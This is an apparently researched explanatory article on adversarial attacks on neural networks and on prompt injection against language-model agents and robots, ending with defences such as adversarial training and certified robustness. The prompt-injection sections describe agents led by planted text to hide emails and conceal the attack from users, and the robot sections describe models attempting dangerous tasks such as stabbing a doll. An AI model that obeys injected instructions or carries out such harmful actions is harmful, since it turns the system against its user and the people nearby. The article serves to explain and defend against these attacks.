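Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this weakness to the near-linearity of networks. Engineers build networks from parts that respond almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, but it also lets many small changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. Most researchers accepted this explanation by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which proposes a rival one. One piece of evidence for near-linearity comes from a strongly non-linear type of network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The attack still made it wrong 55.4% of the time, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on normal images. However, such networks generalise poorly.

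*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, with a bend where two pieces meet. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and there were more bends in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does refute the claim that the network is linear between the two images. It is weaker evidence against the argument that many small changes add up, since the network's output can still climb steadily along a path with many slight bends, and an iterated attack can adjust its direction at each bend.

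Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data instead. They divide the patterns that help to predict a label into robust features, which still predict it after small changes to the pixels, and non-robust features, which do not. A dog's floppy ear is robust, while a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs is non-robust. Standard training rewards a network for using both kinds, so an attacker can fool it by changing only the non-robust ones.

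In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a collection until a network assigned it a randomly chosen wrong label, then stored it under that label. A photograph filed under "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained on this collection classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well. Only the faint alterations connected the training images to their labels, so the same faint patterns must also be present in real photographs of cats and the other classes. The researchers also made the opposite collection, keeping only the robust features, and networks trained on it in the standard way became somewhat resistant to attack.

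This also explains transfer, since separate networks can learn the same fragile features from the data. Shortcuts such as a metal marker on an X-ray fail when the network moves to a second hospital, but a fragile feature such as a faint texture might predict the disease equally well at every hospital. Testing on new patients would then never reveal the weakness, because the feature fails only when someone tampers with it.

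Later papers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations of images from them alone, and denies that they are real features in that sense. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are less alien than they look, because they are entangled with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples do not use fragile features. It calls these examples bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

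One explanation is geometrical and depends on the number of inputs. Suppose a network mislabels only one in a thousand noisy versions of a photograph with 150,528 values. If the boundary between the right label and the wrong one is flat near the photograph, this error rate puts the boundary about $3.1\sigma$ away, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise on each value. A typical noisy version is $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\sigma$ away. The nearest wrongly labelled image is therefore about 125 times closer to the photograph than the noisy images that the network almost always gets right. Random noise rarely crosses the boundary because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. Bending the boundary would not help much, because by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other shape with the same error rate keeps typical noisy images further from an error than a flat boundary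 does.

On this account, any network with a small error rate under noise will have adversarial examples, whatever it learned. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a similar claim. If most networks of this type are vulnerable, the peculiarities of one training set cannot be the main cause. But if geometry were the whole explanation, people should be vulnerable too, because the eye also takes in an enormous number of values. Changes this small do not seem to fool people.

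The remaining explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it can keep fully separate by letting them overlap slightly. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 fully separate features, but it can hold many more if they overlap. The overlaps usually do little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them a little. If 1,000 features each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.05 and the attacker shifts each one by 0.1 in the right direction, the effects add up, as thousands of small pixel changes do, and "stop sign" moves by 5.

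Szegedy and colleagues picked random combinations of units in a layer and looked up the images that activated each combination most strongly. These images had as much in common as those that activated a single unit, so the network evidently spreads its features across many units. This result is consistent with superposition but is weak evidence for it, because a layer with exactly as many features as units, each spread over all of them without any overlap, would give the same result.

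These explanations can all be partly right. The adding-up argument explains why tiny changes are enough, and shared fragile features explain better than geometry why separately trained networks fail on the same images. The disagreement matters most for choosing a remedy. If networks are vulnerable because they use real but fragile information, adversarial training, which teaches them to ignore it, should somewhat reduce their accuracy on ordinary images. In Communications of the ACM, Ilyas accepts that loss and says the lower accuracy may be the more realistic estimate. Oscar Deniz, a computer scientist in Spain, told the same magazine that "the problem is not in the data" but in current forms of machine learning, which would mean that engineers need different models.

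### Confident answers to meaningless images

An attacker can fool a network without starting from a real photograph. According to Communications of the ACM, in 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues evolved abstract patterns and television-like static that networks classified as cheetahs, armadillos and motorcycles. Researchers call these fooling images.

Random noise sometimes fools a network without being designed to. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Nearly half of these false digits were 5s, and none were 8s.

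Part of the cause is the last step of most image networks, which turns the scores for the possible labels into probabilities that must add up to 1. "None of these" is not an option unless engineers add it. What counts is how far one score is above the others, not whether any of them is high. With 1,000 labels, if one score is 10 points above the other 999, its probability is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 96\%,$$

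even if all 1,000 scores are lower than they would be for any real photograph.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) describes a way to make fooling images that are almost blank. The method starts with a black image and a target label. It sets one colour value of one randomly chosen pixel to a random level, checks the network's confidence in the target label, and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. It repeats this 50,000 times. The attacker needs the network's confidence scores but not its weights.

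They tried it on three networks, for each of the 1,000 labels in ImageNet.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.6% |

For ResNet-50, that is about 630 coloured dots on a black background. The lower means show that some labels were harder to produce in the two older networks. ViT-B/16, a transformer and a more recent design than the other two, was the easiest to fool. Higher accuracy on real photographs did not make the networks harder to fool with images that showed no real object.

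Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with 12,000 fooling images under a new label. Given three times as many attempts, their method got median confidence back to at least 97% in all three networks. This is a weak test of retraining, because they updated only the last layer of each network. All three designs date from 2020 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to newer models that take in both images and text. An attacker would also need tens of thousands of tries with exact confidence scores, which an online service might allow but a car would not. Anyone who looked at the images would see that something was wrong, so the method is most useful against systems that no person watches.

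### Altered signs and objects

An attacker in the street cannot edit the pixels inside a car's camera, so they have to alter what it sees, such as a road sign. A change of two brightness steps on a printed sign would disappear as the light shifted or the car came closer. Physical attacks therefore tend to change a small area a lot, as stickers do. The attacker simulates the sign at many distances, angles and light levels and searches for a pattern that fools the network on average across them.

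This works on real objects. In 2017 a team from the University of Michigan put bright stickers on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Other researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a texture that made an image network label it a rifle from many viewpoints. The security company McAfee used only a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign to make an older Tesla's camera system misread the limit by 50 mph.

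Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, objected that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can more easily remove the sign. This is a fair point about hiding signs and should temper claims about how much new danger stickers add, but it applies less well to making a car detect a sign that isn't there. A missing sign also endangers human drivers, who may report it, whereas they might ignore a few stickers for weeks.

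### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues tested sticker attacks on four car models. Two attacks worked, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The researchers looked into why the attacks did so much worse than in the original papers, and found that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory.

Researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

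With such a memory, a sticker that hides a sign has to work the whole time the car is approaching, because a single detection is enough to store the sign. A poster that imitates a sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$. Then

$$P(\text{hide a real sign}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{fake a sign}) = 1 - (1 - p)^m.$$

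With $p = 0.5$ and five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

Earlier papers mostly reported the share of video frames in which an attack worked, which can be badly misleading for a car with a memory. One attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames when the attacker had full access to the network, but Wang and colleagues calculated that it would defeat a system with a memory only 6.6% of the time. Memory can also reverse the ranking of attacks. In one earlier paper, the hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the faking attack. Once the calculation includes memory, faking succeeds 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%.

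The formulas treat frames as independent, which is doubtful. The same sticker in the same light may work in every frame or in none, which would bring both probabilities closer to $p$. The researchers also tested only attacks that hide signs on the cars, so the prediction about faking signs remains untested there.

Memory also cannot be the whole reason the attacks failed, because the one car that showed no memory withstood all six attacks on it, and the only car the stickers fooled did have a memory. Four cars are too few to be sure, but the attacks probably failed in large part because the carmakers' networks differ from the ones used to design the stickers.

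The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, with three runs for each combination. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign. At 35 mph it takes about 3 seconds and has fewer chances to detect the sign, so hiding it might be easier on a real road than in these tests.

### False faces and fingerprints

A face or fingerprint system compares a new scan with a stored template and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. An impostor can hold up a photograph, wear a mask or press a moulded copy of a fingerprint onto the reader. The match may then be correct, because the copy has the account holder's ridges, but the system has wrongly accepted it as a living finger.

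Manufacturers therefore add liveness checks, which look for signs such as blinking, depth or a pulse. If the check is itself a network trained on known kinds of fake, a mask made of a new material is a distribution shift, and the check may be brittle in the same way as other networks.

Other attacks target the matching. Glasses with a printed pattern can make a network mistake the wearer for someone else, though the two look nothing alike to a human. Some systems update the stored template after each successful scan to keep up with ageing. An attacker may be able to exploit this by submitting a series of scans, each only slightly different from the last, that gradually turn the template into a picture of someone else.

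### Interference with cameras and microphones

Someone can also attack a sensor without placing any object in the scene. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested such attacks on robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. They interfered with the cameras in six ways and with the microphone in two.

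A laser pointed at a camera can overwhelm its sensor with light, and electromagnetic interference can corrupt the picture on its way to the computer. Ultrasound can blur the picture by shaking the motion sensor in an image-stabilised camera, which makes the stabiliser correct for movement that never happened. Microphones also respond to some ultrasonic signals, so an attacker can drown out a spoken instruction or add words to it without people hearing the attack.

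The researchers first simulated the attacks and then used them on a real robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down. The table gives the number of successful attempts out of ten for each of four models.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 | pi0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Laser glare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected image | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
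| Ultrasonic blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| False words added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

When a laser blinded their cameras, the robot arms dropped objects, hit their surroundings, grasped the wrong things or moved erratically. A blinded person would also fail at the task, but would probably stop.

The real results differ from the simulated ones for some attacks, although Lu and colleagues say the two agree strongly. In simulation, pi0 completed between 77% and 98% of its tasks under the strongest projected image, depending on the set of tasks. On the real arm, it succeeded in one of ten attempts at a single task. The real models had learned the task from only an hour of recordings, which may have made them more brittle, and ten attempts is a small sample. Even so, an engineer who relied on the simulation would have badly underestimated the risk.

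OpenVLA-OFT's seven successes without an audible instruction may reflect a shortcut more than robustness. With no instruction, the model completed 97.6% of simulated tasks in a set where each scene had its own instruction, but 10.2% in a set where the same scene could come with different instructions. The model could apparently infer the task from how the table looked, which protects it against a jammed microphone only if the same scene always calls for the same task.

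The false words told the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT, which its designers had modified to follow instructions more closely, did worst, failing all ten attempts. The microphone picked up the words, speech recognition turned them into text, and the model treated that text as part of its user's instruction. This is a spoken form of prompt injection, in which text placed in material that a language model reads works as a command.

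## How are language models and agents misled by what they read?

The false words that froze the robot arm reached its model as plain text, with no sign of who had spoken them. Assistants that read emails, web pages and documents have the same weakness, which an attacker can exploit by writing something the model will read.

### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to check her inbox for urgent messages. The program around the model joins the developer's standing instructions, her request and the text of her emails into one long sequence of tokens, known as the prompt. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next,

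$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n).$$

The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation. Any token in it can influence the result, whoever wrote that token.

Developers mark where each part of the prompt begins and train models to give the developer's and the user's words priority over everything else. But the marks are also tokens, and they influence the output only through what the model learned from training examples. This learned behavior can fail on wording that the examples did not cover.

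When the model in an agent writes a request to a tool, such as one that marks an email as read, the surrounding program carries it out, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. Suppose one of the emails is an advertisement containing text that the model treats as an instruction. The model's next output may then be a tool request that serves the advertiser. The program will carry out this request with the office worker's permissions, because it looks just like one made on her behalf.

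In one test case from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The agent's log would show what happened, but such logs are usually too long and complicated for a person to check.

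### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the two are easy to confuse. *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, defines jailbreaking as users designing prompts to get around a model's safety measures. Someone who talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon knowingly breaks the developer's rules. In the inbox example, the user has done nothing wrong, and a third party has turned her assistant against her.

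Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaking but much less against injection. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them. An injected instruction can be for something harmless in itself, such as marking an email as read, which the office worker may well ask for tomorrow. To resist injection, the model has to correctly identify whose instructions it is following.

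Sources differ on what counts as prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* cites Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. Liu typed the attack himself, so by the distinction above it was closer to a jailbreak. It still worked the same way as a prompt injection, because his sentence and Microsoft's instructions were in one sequence and the model followed his sentence. The attack exposed Microsoft's instructions but harmed no users.

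Researchers have also shown third-party attacks on products in use. Dziemian and colleagues cite half a dozen such reports from 2024 and 2025, most by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

### The comparison with databases

Programmers have known about a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Some are carelessly programmed to build each command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types text that the database processes as part of the command, the database may reveal or change records that the visitor should not have access to.

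Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the gap. The text therefore can't change that structure, whatever it contains. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed the two problems were alike. A database treats commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so there is no separation to enforce. Developers can mark the data or train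 the model to ignore instructions in it, but he describes such measures as adding the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it.

A different design of language model might separate instructions from data, but somebody would still have to decide which text was which. Although a visitor's name is never a database command, a web page can contain instructions that an agent should carry out, such as installation steps the user has asked it to follow. Whether a sentence is an instruction or data can therefore depend on what the user wanted, which the user may not have stated.

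David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. On this view, developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit the damage. At worst, an attacker can use an agent to do anything they could do with direct access to its tools. An agent that can only summarise text might mislead its user, while one that can also send payments might empty an account. David C says that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

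### How often attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest public test, a contest with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models from late 2025, in 41 scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

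The paper's authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the test was not fully independent of the developers. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, so it would have been hard for them to favour one.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid the attack from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

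On the other hand, participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The paper calls its results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The attackers' extra knowledge supports that claim, but because of the rule about hiding the attack, the success rates may understate how often agents took the harmful action.

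The success rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes make up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The ranking of models needs some care too, because most of them ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can produce before answering, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with it.

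A low rate per attempt does not protect a system that an attacker can try repeatedly, because one success is enough, as it is for a fake sign shown to a car that remembers signs. With $p = 1\%$ per attempt and 100 independent attempts, the same formula gives a chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} = 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and at 8.5% the attacker needs eight. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so having to send even 140 is not much of an obstacle.

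Real attempts are not independent, and an average can hide large differences between scenarios. Suppose the 1% arises because attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario then has only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker who knows which scenario is weak will almost certainly succeed. In the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks by the end.

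They could also reuse successful strategies, some of which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models, much as an altered image designed for one network often fools another. But the researchers also collected 95 successful attacks on the Chinese model Qwen that failed on every model whose weights are private.

### Newer models

Gray Swan ran the contest five more times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Smaller studies give some idea of how 2026 models perform. *SIR* (2026) tested an automated attack on agents that operate a computer, using 50 cases. The table gives the attack's success rate, as a percentage, for three of seven possible attacker goals.

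| Attacker's aim | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Change permissions | 50 | 0 | 17 |
| Disrupt a service | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The bottom row is based on at most four cases, so a single different outcome would change it by at least 25 points. The data theft figures are based on at least ten cases, which makes them more reliable, though the sample is still small. On all three models, the attack deleted or tampered with files more often than it stole data. These figures are shares of cases, so they aren't directly comparable to the contest's much lower 0.5%, which is a share of attempts. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts at each case would succeed in about 39% of cases.

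Newer and larger models seem to resist these attacks better. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that draw up compliance documents from technical material with attacks planted in it. The average success rate of the attacks was 10.7% on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on the older GPT-4o, and between 84% and 90% on three small models with public weights. The five models differ in size, training and age, so the study cannot show which of these made the difference. The source documents were also synthetic.

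The averages also combine attacks with very different success rates. Against Claude Sonnet 5, attempts to override instructions never worked and three other kinds of attack worked at most 5% of the time, so at least one remaining kind must have worked much more often to bring the average to 10.7%. Against GPT-4o, falsifying the content worked every time, but trying to override instructions worked only 30% of the time. Perhaps models have learned in training to distrust text that sounds like a command but can't easily tell a false specification from a real one.

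Attackers are improving as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used language models to write prompt injections and found that more capable models wrote better ones.

### Signs that robots read

Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes how industrial robots traditionally ran fixed programs inside metal cages. A notice on the wall could not change what those robots did. Some newer robots get their plans from a vision-language model, which processes any text in the camera's view along with the rest of the scene.

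Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested this on a robot arm that sorts objects. They placed 20 misleading notices in the scene, varying the layout and the wording of the user's command. Over 5,670 trials, the notices misled GPT-4o 27.0% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 5.0%. Notices that claimed to come from someone in authority worked on all three models. Qwen's weights are public, so the poor results of the small public models in the compliance study do not apply to public models in general.

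Plain printed signs often have no effect on a model, but an attacker can make them more effective by tuning them. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on a study in which a computer searched for effective wording and then adjusted the sign's appearance. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone chose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time. The attack succeeded 92% of the time in a fuller simulation and 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research system for driving. In one example, the model detected the pedestrians and still chose to turn towards them.

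The headline goes further than the evidence. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that the physical test used a small robotic car inside a university building, where the attack worked in different lighting. Cars on sale may not use a language model to decide how to drive. Any car that did would face a harder version of the problem with the installation steps, because it has to obey road signs and so could not simply ignore text in its surroundings.

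### Blurred cameras and dangerous tasks

A robot's model can also do harm without any planted text, because the danger is missing from its picture. In November 2026, Robocurve, a US company that tests robots, published an experiment on this called *You Can't See Everything*. It gave five current models control of a pair of real robot arms and told them to do five dangerous things that they should refuse to do, such as pouring water into a toaster, mixing bleach with ammonia, and stabbing an object on the table that was in fact a baby doll.

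Each model saw the scene in one of three ways. The video was clear, or blurred, or edited so that the danger looked harmless, with an apple in place of the doll and a pot in place of the toaster. There were 300 trials of each kind. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number in which the model attempted the task:

| Video | Attempts out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
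| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 | 97% |

The 97% figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement, because a person working from the same edited video would also have stabbed what looked like an apple. The 88% is more troubling, because a careful person who could not make out what was on the table would have stopped to check. Blur can also come from a dirty lens, while editing the video requires access to the robot's camera feed.

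Gemini 4 Argon attempted 45% of the blurred tasks, while the other four models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, attempted between 97% and 100%, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*. With edited video, Gemini attempted 85% of its trials (51 of 60), so the others must have attempted all of theirs.

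The experiment also helps to explain an earlier one. In September, Robocurve gave robots dangerous instructions with unaltered video, and Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a doll but none of the 80 others. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* points out that only the doll task named a violent act and only the doll task had a human-like target, so either could have caused the refusals. In November the picture changed between trials, and most models refused to stab the doll when they could see it clearly. They tried in 85% of trials when it was blurred and in all of them when it looked like an apple, so the target in the picture evidently matters a good deal.

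These rates measure attempts, not injuries. The bottles were empty and the power strip was not live. Another AI model judged whether each robot had attempted its task, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. Robots often fail at tasks they attempt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that language models controlling a robot arm's movements at a low level completed a full task at most 5.5% of the time. But these failures don't offer much protection, since GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 dangerous tasks it attempted in Robocurve's September test.

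## Can networks be made to resist deception?

Engineers can make a network harder to deceive, mainly by attacking it during training. They can sometimes prove that no very small change to an image will fool it. Nobody has found a method that stops every attack a determined person might try, so it also matters how much harm a deceived system can do.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each image an attacker could make within a set limit:

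$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change, which can alter each value in the image by at most $\varepsilon$. The training program handles the problem's two levels in turn. It first holds the weights fixed and runs an iterated attack on each image to find the change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image with the correct label. The new weights have new weak points, so the program runs new attacks on the next batch. If each attack takes ten steps, the program computes slopes eleven times per image instead of once, so training takes about eleven times as much computation.

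Training a network to resist deception usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose a shape in the picture gives the right answer 90% of the time, and no small change can disguise it. Suppose also that 10,000 pixels each lean towards the right label by 0.002 on average, with a random variation of 0.1. Together the pixels lean by 20, with a variation of 10, and give the right answer 97.7% of the time. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.004, about one brightness step, can make them lean by 20 towards the wrong label, and they are then right only 2.3% of the time. Ordinary training rewards a network for relying on the pixels, while adversarial training rewards it for relying on the shape, which lowers accuracy by almost 8 points when nobody is attacking.

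*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drawback for the 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, a public catalogue. The table gives the most robust model for each of three sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain pictures 32 pixels square, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Clean accuracy is the percentage of images a model gets right without an attack, and robust accuracy is the percentage under attack.

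| Images | Largest change per value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 | 96.08 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 | 91.0 |

An attack of this strength brings an ordinary network's accuracy close to zero, so 75.28% is a large improvement. But the robust CIFAR-10 model also makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary one. Adversarial training accounts for only part of this gap, because the best ordinary model also has a different design. Ordinary networks closer in design to the robust one score about 96%. Among the 41 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary network of the same design, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 points.

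The newest model in the catalogue dates from 2024, so a later model may have beaten 75.28%, but recent gains look modest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small network's accuracy under a group of attacks by 4.99%, again with some loss of clean accuracy. Perfect accuracy under attack is not a sensible target either. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as models and training sets grew, partly because some of the altered images also fooled people.

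### What the 75% leaves out

The threat model for the CIFAR-10 figure lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the 256-step scale, using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. A better attack could therefore lower the figure but not raise it.

This threat model excludes stickers, which change a few pixels by far more than 8 steps. It also excludes tilting a sign or tinting the light. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, changes in hue and saturation alone can push image networks below 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers use the 8-step limit because it is easy to state and test, but attackers don't have to stay within it. A model with 75% robust accuracy may do much worse against a printed poster, and researchers can't estimate how much worse from the benchmark.

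### Proof by adding noise

Robust accuracy measures a system's performance only against the attacks that testers ran. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the system's answer.

Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for networks of any size. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise of strength $\sigma$ to each, runs the network on all of them, and reports the most common label. Suppose the network would answer "stop sign" on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. Then no attacker can change the reported label by moving the original image less than

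$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normally distributed quantity falls below with probability $p$.

The proof works because altering the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and after a small move the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. The share of "stop sign" answers falls fastest when the boundary between "stop sign" and every other answer is flat and the attacker moves the image straight toward it. In that case, a move of distance $d$ reduces the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$. With a boundary of any other shape, the attacker has to move the image at least as far to bring the share down to one half.

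If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is $0.5 \times 2.33 \approx 1.16$, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, that is

$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.003$$

per value, or about three quarters of one brightness step. The guarantee doesn't even cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which changes three values by 1 and so has a length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. A sticker on 1% of the photograph that moves each value beneath it by 0.5 has a length of about 19, more than sixteen times the radius.

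There is no easy way to make the radius much bigger. Noise of 0.5 is already half the distance from black to white, and stronger noise makes the network less consistent, which lowers $p$. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 only increases the radius to 1.55. The system also has to estimate $p$ by sampling. To establish with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same label, and a car would have to repeat this for every camera frame it certified. Even then, the proof shows only that the answer is stable, so if the network misreads the original sign, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer.

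### Formal verification

Formal verification works out what the network can output over every permitted image, without using noise. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which compute a weighted sum and either pass it on if it is positive (on) or output zero (off). Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network becomes linear, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly determine whether any permitted change produces a wrong label.

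The trouble is the number of on-off patterns, which can be as high as $2^k$ if $k$ units could go either way. Fifty such units can give about $10^{15}$ patterns, and a computer checking a million per second could need 36 years to get through them.

Practical verifiers avoid much of this work by finding units that cannot switch. Small changes to the input can together shift a first-layer unit by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. If the absolute values of its weights add up to 20 and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, the unit can shift by at most 0.63. If its weighted sum is 2 on the original image, it therefore stays on for every permitted image, and the verifier can treat it as linear. In later layers the inputs are uncertain, so the possible ranges widen and more units remain undecided, especially in large networks or when larger changes are permitted.

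Wurm (2026) explains in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking whether the outputs of a ReLU network stay within given limits is co-NP-complete. Anyone who has found a violation can demonstrate it quickly, but no known method can quickly prove the absence of violations for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result describes the worst case. Many networks are easier to check, and the developers of verification tools compare their tools in a yearly competition. But an extra undecided unit can double the work, so faster computers help only a little.

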